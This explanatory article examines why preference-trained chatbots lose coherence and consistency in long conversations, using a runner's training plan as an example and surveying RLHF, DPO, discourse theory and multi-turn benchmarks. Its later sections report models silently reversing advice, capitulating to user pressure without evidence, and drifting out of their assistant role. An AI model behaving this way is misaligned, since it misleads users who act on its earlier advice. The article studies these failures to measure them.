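# Coherence and consistency in long AI conversations: what preference data leaves out and how to measure it

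## How are chatbots trained from human preferences?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Current chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large collections of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Learning to predict text is not enough to make a good assistant, so developers train the network further, largely on judgements of which of two replies is better. A long conversation can still lack coherence or consistency even when no single reply in it is bad. Coherence is how well the parts of a conversation connect to each other and to its purpose. Consistency is whether later replies fit the assistant's earlier claims, the facts and instructions the user gave, and the assistant's stated role.

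Suppose a woman who has never raced tells a chatbot that she wants to run ten kilometres three months from now, and asks how to begin. The assistant recommends easy runs, slow enough to talk through, with a little more distance each week. She then mentions that she injured her knee last year and asks how many days a week she should run. "Three at most," the assistant answers, "with a rest day after each run so that the knee can recover." She asks about shoes, and it suggests a cushioned pair that she has tried on in a shop. Finally, she asks for a plan for the coming week. The assistant gives her a tidy timetable with a run every day from Monday to Friday, each with a distance and a pace.

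The timetable contradicts the second reply because it has two runs too many and no rest days between them. She had reported no improvement in her knee to justify the change, and the assistant did not mention that it was changing its advice. Someone who saw only the last request and reply would still find little to object to.

### Turns, history and the context window

A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply, so the conversation in the running example has four turns. A reply's history is everything said before it. The timetable's history is the first three turns and the user's request for a plan.

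Lambert's *Lecture 2*, from a course on post-training (the training that comes after prediction on raw text), describes how a model receives a conversation. Software combines the entire history into one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each speaker begins and ends. The sequence may start with a system message that gives background instructions, such as a persona or constraints. The model then produces its reply token by token until it generates an end marker. When the user writes again, the software builds a new, longer sequence and the process repeats.

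The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can process at once. If a conversation outgrows it, the software has to cut or summarize the older part, and the model may then contradict something that is no longer in its input. That cannot explain the timetable, because four short turns fit easily into any modern window and the advice about three runs was still in the input. But the basic mechanism keeps no separate list of the assistant's commitments, so the model has to find the old advice in the text again for every reply. How reliably it does so depends on its training.

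### From written examples to preference pairs

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Much of today's practice descends from that recipe. The general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. To train GPT-3 this way, researchers had about 40 contractors write good answers to prompts, and used about 13,000 prompts in all. Datasets have since grown much larger. Lambert considers around a million prompts sufficient, and language models now write most of the answers. When an example is a conversation of several turns, developers normally train the model on only the assistant's words. They can include every assistant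 reply or just the last one. Either way, the model learns to write a good next reply to a given history.

People find it much easier to recognize the better of two answers than to write a good one, so the second kind of data consists of preference pairs. Ouyang and colleagues showed their labellers between four and nine replies to the same prompt and asked them to rank the replies. A ranking of four replies yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the dataset contained many more pairs than its 33,000 prompts. The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

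Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes the more familiar arrangement, in which a labeller chats with the model, sees two candidate replies and picks one. Some forms also let the labeller rate how strongly they prefer one reply, but training commonly keeps only which reply won. The winner was judged better than the other reply, but both may have been wrong. Many developers now have a language model choose instead of a human, and nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and machine judgements their latest models were trained on.

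Lambert notes that in a conversation of several turns, the labeller normally gives a preference only at the final prompt. This produces a final-reply comparison, in which the two sides share the same history and differ only in the last reply. In the running example, a labeller would see two different timetables after the same three turns and the same request. In a whole-conversation comparison, the two sides differ over several turns. For instance, the assistant might allow three runs a week and keep to that advice in one version, but change it in the other. Some interfaces ask for a choice at every turn. The conversation then usually continues from the chosen reply, so each choice is again between two replies to the same history.

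Comparing longer stretches of behaviour is the older idea. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare trajectory segments, each a run of several observations and actions, from simulated robots and Atari games. The two segments generally began from different situations. This made the judgements harder to interpret, since a segment could look better merely because it had started from a better place, but the method worked despite this. When researchers applied the approach to chatbots, they had people compare single replies instead.

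### The reward model and the Bradley-Terry formula

Training requires far more judgements than labellers can supply, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict what the labellers would choose. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the language model. The developers replace the last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number.

The link between these numbers and people's choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a judge prefers A is

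P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a timetable with three runs scores 3 and one with five runs scores 1. The gap is 2, and exp(2) is about 7.39, so the odds are about 7.39 to 1 in favour of the three-run timetable. That is a probability of 7.39/8.39, or about 88%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%.

Training uses this formula to work back from the labellers' choices to the scores. For each pair in the dataset, the software uses the current scores to compute the probability of the labeller's actual choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the labeller did pick the three-run plan, the penalty is about 0.13. If the reward model had scored the plans the other way round, the labeller's choice would have had a probability of only 12% and a penalty of about 2.13. The software adjusts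 the network's weights to reduce the average penalty, which over many pairs raises the scores of preferred replies and lowers those of rejected ones. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by labellers who had supplied training data and about 70% of those made by other labellers, which is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed among themselves.

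The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 103 and 101 give the same 88% as scores of 3 and 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that adding to the scores any quantity that depends only on the prompt, which in a conversation is the whole history, leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that labeller-written answers averaged zero. The formula also assumes that one number per reply is enough to explain people's choices, which Lambert calls "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

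When the reward model scores the timetable, its input is the entire conversation, including the injured knee and the advice to run three times a week, so it has the information needed to detect the contradiction. Whether the contradiction lowers the score depends on how often labellers rejected replies in the training pairs for contradicting earlier ones. The score alone doesn't show the reason for a low rating, since a score of 1 can reflect a contradiction, a clumsy tone or a bad pace for a beginner. Process reward models, which developers use mainly for mathematical reasoning, score each step separately, but somebody has to label the steps first.

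### Three ways to use the pairs

In the original method, the scores are used for reinforcement learning, which makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earn high rewards. The language model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing replies. Ouyang and colleagues drew prompts from a set of about 31,000, had the policy answer them, and scored each answer with the reward model. They then used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to make high-scoring answers more probable. They also subtracted a penalty that grew as the policy moved away from the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. A reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, so without such a penalty the policy can drift toward strange answers that score well without being good.

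Labellers preferred the answers of the biggest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. For long conversations, it matters more that each training episode consisted of one prompt and one reply, and ended with the reward. The advice to run three times a week would be scored before the timetable existed, and the timetable would then be scored with the earlier turns as fixed background, so no reward would cover the two replies together.

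Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It makes the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen reference copy of the model. The adjustment is largest for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two replies' rewards. The ratio between the new model's probability for a reply and the reference copy's can therefore serve as the reward, because the only other term depends on the prompt alone and cancels in the subtraction. DPO takes less compute and is more stable than the full procedure, but it learns from the same pairs, so whatever the pairs leave out is also missing from DPO's training. The dialogue experiments in the DPO paper used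 single-turn exchanges.

Best-of-N selection leaves the language model unchanged. The model generates N replies to the same history, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Developers can also fine-tune the model on these winning replies, which is called rejection sampling. In a longer conversation, selection can run at every turn, as in the *MUSIC* experiments (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Each winning reply joins the history that the next candidates build on, so a poor choice stays in the history for the rest of the conversation.

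### The problem with comparing last replies

Li and colleagues, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, wrote in December 2025 that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations whose two sides differ only in the final turn, and that this leaves coherence and consistency "often underspecified". The datasets take this form largely because a labeller needs much more time to compare two long conversations than two replies. Comparing final replies can still teach a model to avoid a contradiction if only one candidate contains it and the labeller remembers the earlier turn. But if both candidate timetables have five runs, the labeller picks the clearer one, and the model learns about layout but not about the knee. The comparison also can't show that a different second reply would have improved the conversation, because both sides contain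 the same second reply. Good single replies don't show how much of a conversation's quality such comparisons can determine, or whether other data, measurements or training methods would capture the rest.

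## What do coherence and consistency mean in a long conversation?

Coherence is mainly a subject for linguists, who have tried since the 1970s to explain why some sequences of sentences make sense together and others don't. Consistency in conversation is more a subject for the philosophers and logicians who study argument. Their accounts begin with what each speaker has committed to.

### Cohesion and coherence

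In their textbook chapter *Discourse Coherence*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use an example from the computational linguist Jerry Hobbs: "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach." Each sentence is fine on its own, and "he" clearly means John, but a reader can't see how the two are connected and may invent a reason, such as a spinach shortage in France. If the second sentence mentions a conference in Istanbul instead, the connection is clear.

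The pronoun "he" is an instance of cohesion, a term that M. A. K. Halliday and Ruqaiya Hasan made standard in their 1976 book *Cohesion in English*. Cohesion consists of visible links in wording and grammar, such as pronouns that refer back, repeated words, and related words like "knee" and "injury". According to *Reference in discourse analysis*, Halliday and Hasan counted only links between sentences, because a sentence's own structure already holds it together. Software can find these links easily, but they are an unreliable measure of coherence because a text can have either one without the other. For example, "I bought running shoes. Shoes need laces. Laces come in many colours" repeats a word from each sentence to the next but has no point. If a runner asks "Can I go out tomorrow?" and the assistant answers "A thunderstorm is on its way", the two lines share no words but make sense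 together.

Hobbs (1979), in *Coherence and coreference*, explained the difference through coherence relations, which he defined by the inferences a reader can draw from neighbouring passages. For example, one passage may give the reason for another or add detail to it. People look for these relations even where the speaker intended none. Hobbs (2023) recalls that everyone laughed when he proposed running a route he described as muddy, because the mud sounded like his reason for choosing it. If he had called the route short, they would have taken that as his reason and not laughed.

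Bill Mann, Sandra Thompson and Christian Matthiessen began developing a fuller set of relations in about 1983, while working on programs that write text, because they found no theory detailed enough to guide one. In their Rhetorical Structure Theory, or RST, most relations join a nucleus, the more essential part, to a satellite that supports it. When the assistant in the running example advises "Three at most" and adds a rest day so that the knee can recover, the number is the nucleus and the recovery is the satellite. In one formulation, the RST site's *Introduction to RST* defines coherence as the absence of non-sequiturs and gaps, which means that every part has an evident reason to be there and nothing seems to be missing. RST was based on carefully prepared texts, and it suits a single long reply better than an exchange between two speakers.

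Coherence also depends on whether a passage stays focused on the same thing. Grosz, Weinstein and Joshi, in *Centering* (1995), compared two versions of a four-sentence story in which John goes to a music store to buy a piano. Both give the same information, but the version that keeps switching between John and the store is harder to follow than the one that stays with John. Their theory ranks the things each sentence mentions. The highest-ranked one that comes up again in the next sentence links the two sentences, and a passage is more coherent when this link stays the same throughout. A careless pronoun can break the link. In another of their stories, Terry phones Tony at six in the morning, and readers first take "he" in "he was sick and furious" to mean Terry, although Tony is the sick one. These examples all have a single speaker, and the paper leaves the effects of turn-taking to later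 work.

### Local and global coherence

Coherence relations and centering mostly explain local coherence, which in a chat is how well neighbouring turns fit together and how well the sentences within one reply do. The most familiar local link in conversation is between a question and its answer. In *On the Organization of Sequences as a Source of “Coherence” in Talk-in-Interaction*, Schegloff starts by observing that talk comes in clumps, and that speakers understand the successive contributions in a clump as related to one another in an orderly way.

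Global coherence is how well all the parts of a conversation fit its purpose. Grosz and Sidner, in *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (1986), proposed that every discourse has an overall purpose, which is the reason for having it, and that each segment has a smaller purpose that contributes to the overall one. A discourse purpose has its effect only if the other side recognizes it, unlike a private aim such as impressing the listener. The runner's purpose is to be ready for ten kilometres in three months. Her question about shoes has nothing to do with how often she should run, but it belongs in the conversation because good shoes also help her get ready.

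A conversation can be locally coherent and globally incoherent. Suppose the assistant answers the runner's question about shoes, then explains how factories make the soles, then describes rubber plantations, and ends with the history of the rubber trade. Each passage builds on the one before, but only the first helps her run. A sudden "Now, back to your plan" would restore global coherence, even though it wouldn't follow from the passage before it. If the runner had asked about rubber herself, the assistant would be right to follow her, because she can change the conversation's purpose.

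Grosz and Sidner doubted that any fixed list of relations between passages could explain coherence, because the purposes behind conversations are too varied. The digression about rubber supports their view, since every step of it would fit a relation on such a list. A practical weakness of their own theory is that somebody has to work out what the purpose is. They assumed that each discourse has a single purpose, and said this assumption would prove too strong. Many people open a chatbot with several aims or no definite aim, which makes global coherence harder to judge.

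### What the speakers have committed to

The philosopher Charles Hamblin suggested in 1970 that a theory of dialogue should give each participant a commitment store, a running record of what that participant has stated or accepted and not withdrawn. *Dialethic Dialogue* (1998) describes a later system of this kind. When one participant makes a statement, it normally enters both stores, on the assumption that people agree with what they hear unless they object. Withdrawing a statement removes it. The listener can challenge a statement by asking why it is true, and the speaker then normally has to give a reason or withdraw it.

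The store records what the participants said, whatever they privately believe. We can therefore say that a chatbot has contradicted itself without settling whether a language model believes anything. After the second turn of the example conversation, the assistant's store contains the runner's knee injury, which it accepted, and its own advice to run at most three days a week with a rest day after each run. The timetable then adds runs on five consecutive days. Because the assistant has withdrawn nothing, the store now contains both the advice and a schedule that contradicts it.

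That is not yet a fault under Hamblin's rules. A store may contain contradictions, and the speaker has to withdraw one of the conflicting statements only when the other participant notices the conflict and demands a resolution. This rule suits a debate, where each side watches for the other's slips, but it is too lenient for an assistant because the runner might follow the timetable without ever noticing the conflict.

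Statements are only part of what a conversation establishes. The philosopher David Lewis compared conversation to baseball, where the score includes the inning, strikes, balls and outs as well as the runs. A conversation's score includes what the speakers take for granted and which actions are permissible. Sider's *Lewis on Scorekeeping* quotes the line "What play is correct depends on the score." User instructions fit this picture well. Once the runner has asked for distances in miles, a plan in kilometres is an incorrect move, although it would have been fine one turn earlier.

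Lewis also noticed that the score tends to adjust so that whatever someone says counts as correct. In an example from *Scorekeeping in a Therapeutic Language Game*, if a speaker mentions that Fred's children are asleep, listeners who did not know that Fred had children usually start to believe that he does. This process, called accommodation, saves people a lot of explaining, but it also helps an assistant's mistakes pass unnoticed. If the assistant writes "now that your knee has healed", the easiest response for a user is to go along with it.

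The philosopher Robert Stalnaker called the shared part of this record the common ground, which is what the participants accept for the purposes of the conversation and believe the others accept too. In his view, to assert something is to propose adding it to the common ground. Antonsen (2018), in *Scorekeeping*, argues that this view is compatible with the commitment account, since a speaker who asserts something both proposes an addition and takes on a commitment. The psychologist Herbert Clark stressed that speakers have to work to establish common ground. They look for evidence that the other person has understood them well enough to go on. The assistant gave such evidence in its second reply when it tied the rest days to the runner's knee, and from then on she could reasonably assume that the plan took her injury into account.

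### Kinds of inconsistency

Together, these accounts explain why consistency covers more than an assistant's own claims. When the assistant accepted the runner's facts and instructions, they became part of the record, as did any role it took on. At least five kinds of inconsistency are possible.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | The assistant advises three runs a week and then writes a plan with five. |
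| Contradicting the user's facts | She has mentioned her knee injury, and it writes "since you have never been injured". |
| Dropping an instruction | She asked for miles, and two turns later it goes back to kilometres. |
| Changing role or values | It begins as a cautious coach and ends by telling her to run through the pain. |
| Reversing a position without saying so | It recommends cushioned shoes and later argues that beginners should avoid them. |

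Self-contradiction and silent reversal can look identical in a transcript. In a silent reversal, the assistant has changed its position and would defend the new one, whereas in a plain contradiction it would still assert both claims if asked about them separately. A follow-up question such as "How many days a week should I run?" may show which one occurred. Both harm the runner in much the same way, because she can't tell which advice to follow.

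Contradictions often depend on something that nobody has stated. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish ♠, especially dolphins ♥*, collected a conversation in which a chatbot says it is a stay-at-home mom and then, when asked how many children it has, replies that it has none yet. The two replies conflict only for a reader who knows what a stay-at-home mom is. Nie and colleagues define a contradiction as a last utterance that conflicts with any information given earlier in the dialogue. This definition covers conflicts with facts the user has given but not dropped instructions, because a plan in kilometres doesn't make a request like "Please use miles" false.

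Role and values are harder still, because an assistant may never have stated them. In *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, Krabbe (1999) distinguishes commitments that speakers take on openly from "dark-side commitments", which others can only infer from the speakers' background or behaviour. A system message that sets up a cautious coach makes the commitment open enough, but if the assistant has merely been cautious for twenty turns, judges have to infer the commitment and may disagree about what it is.

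### How the properties come apart

The chatbot with no children gave a coherent answer because it replied to exactly the question its partner asked, but the answer was also inconsistent. The runner's timetable is coherent in the same way. It follows her request in a sensible order and serves her purpose, except in the one respect she was promised.

The spinach example is the opposite case, because liking spinach doesn't conflict with taking a train. The RST site makes the same point with a short text on Charles Darwin, in which his contribution to geology is evidence that he worked as a geologist. If the text denied that the contribution was evidence, it would become "incoherent, but not contradictory".

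Neither property guarantees truth. Suppose the assistant tells the runner in its first reply that ten kilometres is eight miles, and then builds twelve weeks of training around an eight-mile race. The conversation is coherent and consistent, but the distance is wrong, since ten kilometres is about 6.2 miles. If the assistant switches to 6.2 miles in week nine without mentioning the change, the conversation becomes more accurate but less consistent. Two contradictory factual claims can't both be true, so a contradiction shows that at least one of them is wrong, though it doesn't show which.

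An assistant could also avoid every contradiction by committing to nothing. If it answered each of the runner's questions with "That depends on your body, so ask a doctor", it would be consistent, on topic and accurate, but she would still have no plan. A measure of consistency alone would score evasive assistants highly.

### When changing position is legitimate

Krabbe, summarizing and extending a theory he developed with Douglas Walton, describes conflicting intuitions about changing one's position. Orderly discussion becomes impossible if a speaker admits a premise, lets the other side build an argument on it and then takes it back. But no dispute could end if nobody gave up a position or a doubt, and a person who never gives way to good arguments is unreasonable. Krabbe's solution is to vary the rules for retraction with the kind of discussion and the kind of commitment being given up.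 Retraction can be fairly free when people are deliberating about what to do, but should be harder in a strict inquiry.

A legitimate revision is a change of position that is justified by new evidence, the discovery of an error or a changed request, and that the assistant acknowledges to the user. A reader can check the transcript for a justification that arose after the assistant took its old position, and for the acknowledgment. The timetable fails both tests. It would have passed if the runner had reported that a physiotherapist had cleared her to run five days a week, and the assistant had replied that this changed its earlier advice.

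A user's repetition or displeasure doesn't count as evidence. If the runner just asks "Are you sure?" and the assistant apologizes and offers five runs, it has acknowledged the change but has no reason for it. An assistant also fails the test if it says "Sorry, I was mistaken" about a correct claim. Models make these mistakes, and they also make the opposite mistake of defending a claim after the user has shown it to be wrong. Judges applying the test could still disagree about how good the new evidence is. A physiotherapist's opinion plainly counts, but the example of a friend who runs every day without trouble is open to debate.

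On the commitment account, an announced revision is not a contradiction, because withdrawing the old claim removes it from the store and leaves nothing for the new claim to conflict with. Nie and colleagues define a contradiction as a last utterance that conflicts with earlier information, with no exception for a speaker who says "I told you three, but I was wrong". A measure built on that wording could penalize an assistant for honest corrections.

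### What an assistant should do about its own error

Suppose that in week nine the assistant realizes the race is 6.2 miles long. Keeping to eight miles would be consistent but would repeat a falsehood, and switching without comment would leave the runner with two incompatible plans. The assistant should tell her right away that the earlier figure was wrong and give her the right one.

Then the assistant has to deal with everything that depended on the error. Krabbe observes that one retraction can force others, because a speaker who gives up a premise must also give up any reasons that worked only together with it and any reasons offered in its support. Separate arguments for the same conclusion can stand. The assistant should therefore recalculate the weekly distances, which it had derived from eight miles, and keep the advice about shoes. It should also ask whether she has already been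 running the longer distances, because correcting the plan doesn't undo that training.

It is less obvious whether the assistant owes her an explanation. Krabbe thinks that someone who retracts an assertion in a critical discussion need not defend the retraction, because the speaker is only conceding a point to an opponent. But the runner is not an opponent, and she has been acting on the advice. Her situation is closer to another of Krabbe's examples, in which a man promises to be home at six for dinner guests and then calls to say he will arrive at ten. He can expect hard questions unless he has a serious reason. A sentence of explanation also helps the runner decide whether to trust the new figure more than the old one. A silent correction is enough for a misspelled word or another slip that nobody could have relied on, and a formal apology would only interrupt the conversation.

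### Why these properties are holistic

Coherence and consistency are relations between parts of a conversation, so examining each part alone cannot reveal them. Nie and colleagues demonstrated this by taking dialogues that ended in a contradiction and removing the earlier turns that the last utterance contradicted, while leaving that utterance unchanged. In one dialogue, a speaker reacts to a meal of Brussels sprouts and liver with "Oh, disgusting" and later calls the same meal delicious. Once the first remark is removed, the second no longer contradicts anything. The procedure produced 2,011 dialogues whose correct label had changed from contradictory to non-contradictory.

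Scoring each reply without its history and averaging the results therefore cannot measure consistency. Suppose an assistant recommends either three or five runs a week, then writes a timetable with either three or five. A judge who sees each reply in isolation gives the three-run advice 8 points and the five-run advice 6. The three-run timetable gets 7, and the five-run timetable, which has a nicer layout, gets 9. The highest average, 8.5, goes to the three-run advice followed by the five-run timetable, although they contradict each other, while both consistent pairs average 7.5.

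| Advice | Timetable | Average score | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs | Three runs | 7.5 | Yes |
| Five runs | Five runs | 7.5 | Yes |
| Three runs | Five runs | 8.5 | No |
| Five runs | Three runs | 6.5 | No |

The conversation with the highest average contradicts itself, and changing the scores could not put both consistent conversations ahead of both inconsistent ones. The two consistent conversations contain, between them, the same four replies as the two inconsistent ones, so each pair's averages add up to the same total (15 here), whatever scores the judge gives. For both consistent conversations to win, their total would have to be larger. Giving the later turn more weight doesn't help, because the two totals remain equal.

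Comparing replies two at a time would catch the inconsistency in the timetable, but not every inconsistency. An assistant might say in separate turns that the runner should go out three times a week, that each run should be five kilometres, and that she should cover twenty kilometres a week. Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three together are not, because three runs of five kilometres add up to only fifteen.

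Coherence also depends on how a reply relates to what came before it. "Try a cushioned pair" makes sense as a reply to a question about shoes but not to one about rest days. At the level of the whole conversation, Grosz and Sidner note that discourse structure is "not strictly decompositional". A segment can contain smaller segments and also remarks that belong to none of them, such as a sentence explaining how the advice on rest, shoes and distance fits together. Such a remark has a function only in relation to the parts it connects.

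These properties can still be checked, but how much of the conversation a judge needs to see depends on the fault. A judge needs only the runner's timetable and the second reply to see that they conflict. If the conversation gradually drifts from her purpose, the change may be noticeable only to someone who reads from the beginning.

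## How do current models fail in long conversations?

Advice like the runner's is hard to score automatically, so most experiments on long conversations use tasks with answers that software can check. Much of this work follows the approach of Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They gave 15 language models the same tasks both in a single message and in pieces over several turns, and the models did much worse when the tasks came in pieces.

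### One request in several pieces

The researchers took about 600 requests from existing benchmarks and split each into short statements, which they call shards. In one request, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the user asks how long it will take him to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready for his snowball fight. Later messages add that his opponent is his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Another language model simulates the user. It reveals at most one shard per turn, choosing whichever suits the conversation and rewording it to fit.

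Suppose Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but eight melt every hour. An assistant that has been told everything except that the snowballs melt may answer that he needs three hours. The correct answer is five, because he gains only 12 snowballs an hour.

The other tasks included Python functions, database queries and captions for tables. Laban and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version of the paper that they scored each conversation by its best answer, so a split request gave the model several attempts instead of one. Average scores still fell by 39%. GPT-4.1's accuracy on database queries, for example, fell from 93% to 46%. When the researchers put all the shards into a single message as a bulleted list, the models kept about 95% of their original scores, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

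The researchers ran each conversation ten times, so they could divide the drop into two parts. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on a request, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by about 16%, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points.

This division can make the loss of ability look smaller than a user would find it. On four of the six tasks, an answer scores 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model solves the snowball problem in all ten runs when it gets the complete request, but in only three of ten when the request comes in pieces. Its aptitude is 100 both times, and only its unreliability changes, from 0 to 100. A small loss of aptitude therefore means the model can still succeed sometimes, but a user who has the conversation once would have a 70% chance of getting a wrong answer.

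Obvious remedies did little. Lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) to zero still left unreliability at around 30 points. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, lost about as much performance as the others. The transcripts suggest that models did worse because they often offered a complete solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then built on that solution instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to those in between.

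Laban and colleagues think the drop in real use is probably larger, because their simulated users never change their minds and always reveal everything in the end. But the 39% figure applies to one demanding kind of conversation, in which the model has to piece a request together, and many real conversations don't require that. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that 36.4% of users' turns in chats with chatbots made sense without any history.

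### Newer models

Laban's team later repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. The average drop shrank only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Performance improved most on Python tasks, where some models lost just 10 to 20%.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., September 2026) reported a replication with 627 requests and five models. All five did worse when the request came in pieces. The gap was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. These are differences on a 100-point scale, so they are not comparable with the 39%, which is a relative drop. The size of the gap also depends on the set-up. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points in the replication but about 28 in the original study, averaged over the six tasks. The safest evidence of progress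 is therefore the comparison within the replication, where GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 6 points less than GPT-4o.

Performance on complete requests did not predict performance in conversation. Grok 4.5 scored highest when it received everything at once, but GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest gap between its scores in the two settings.

### Instructions that fade

The runner's request for miles applies to every later reply, whatever the topic. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measures how long models keep following such standing instructions. The researchers extracted 1,446 of them from real chats, such as "Don't use any pronouns." They kept only instructions that models don't follow by default and that suit almost any topic, so obeying them requires little knowledge of the subject. They then simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each and tested 11 models. After every turn, a model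 judge checked whether the reply obeyed all the instructions in force.

| When the user gave instructions | Average fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 | Fall for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| One at the start and two more later | 63% | 40% |
| Added or replaced at random points | 27% | 9% |

The 63% partly reflects the scoring rule, under which a reply passes only if it obeys every instruction in force. A model that follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 90% of turns with one instruction but only 73% with three. Timing also mattered. When the third instruction arrived in turn 11, accuracy fell below the level in conversations that had three instructions from the start.

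Whenever the user replaced an old instruction with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even late in the conversation. It then declined again, often faster than before. So the models could still follow an instruction after 40 turns if it was recent. The context window can't explain the whole decline, because accuracy also fell in the conversations with random changes, where the user had stated every active instruction within the previous 15 turns. The judge wrongly rejected 11.5% of the test replies that obeyed the instruction, which makes all the scores too low but would not by itself produce a decline over time.

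Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Peking University, built a harder test called *Hy-MultiTurn*. They wrote 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns and tested 22 model configurations on them, including some models both with and without extended thinking. In one conversation, the user complains about cat hair on the couch and, more than 40 turns later, asks for easy flowers to keep at home. Lilies are poisonous to cats, so an answer that recommends them fails even if the rest is helpful.

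| What the model has to do | Best score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Remember a casual remark that limits the answer | 71.2% | 19.2% |
| Obey many accumulated and revised rules | 87.4% | 58.4% |
| Use the latest version of linked facts, such as prices | 90.0% | 19.6% |
| Pick out objects by several attributes | 95.2% | 44.4% |
| Hold back until agreed conditions are met | 64.8% | 49.8% |
| Work out what a distant "it" refers to | 78.0% | 20.8% |

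These scores give partial credit. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, earned 77.2% of the available credit but met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. Ye and colleagues chose the 209 conversations from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so the 41.1% is not a success rate for ordinary chats. The table is more useful for showing how much a model's performance varies by category. Grok 4.5 led in three of the six categories but scored only 48.9% on casual remarks.

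### Losing the role

Some people use chatbots as companions whose personality should stay the same for months. ANCHOR, a benchmark by Venkit and colleagues, tests whether such a companion remains the same character. It covers 2,008 conversations, 27 personas and three ways of storing memories. The main results in *RealCompanion* (2026) are a trajectory accuracy of 44.4% and near-chance recall of the user's state with all three kinds of memory. The companions were therefore weak at both staying in role and remembering, but these totals don't show whether one weakness caused the other.

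Models can also slip out of their default role as a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity, the "Assistant Axis", that tracks how closely a model keeps to this role. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) notes that movement along this axis predicts changes of persona and can coincide with undesirable behaviour. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the content of the user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.77, but only weakly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model acting as a cautious running coach that turns reckless in turn 30 may therefore be reacting to the user's latest message rather than changing gradually over the previous 29 turns.

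A reminder can bring a model back to its role. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift in long programming sessions, scores a model's answers to questions about itself from 0 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged below 1.5 without help. After the researchers inserted a one-sentence reminder that it was an AI assistant, along with one example of a terse reply, the model scored 3 on all five questions. It still did so 20 turns later, the longest gap they tried. Like the replaced instructions in the SEQUOR conversations, this result suggests that the model could still behave as required.

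### Giving way and digging in

Ye and colleagues tested whether models hold back until agreed conditions are met, which comes close to measuring how often models give way without a good reason. In one conversation, a pharmaceutical team says it will quarantine a batch only after a formal trigger, such as a signed hold. Later messages mention a screenshot and an unsigned draft and urge the assistant to act, but none of this counts as a trigger. The user then asks for a table of quarantine actions and the people responsible. The assistant should withhold the table and record what is still missing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest in this category, at 64.8%, and extended thinking helped less here than in any other. A model could also fail because it misjudges whether an unsigned draft counts, so isolating the effect of pressure would require running the same conversation without the urging.

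Pressure can also affect the role a model plays. PPC Land reports that messages accusing a model of performing a routine, such as "You're still hedging", pushed models away from the assistant role. These messages contain no evidence about the model's claims.

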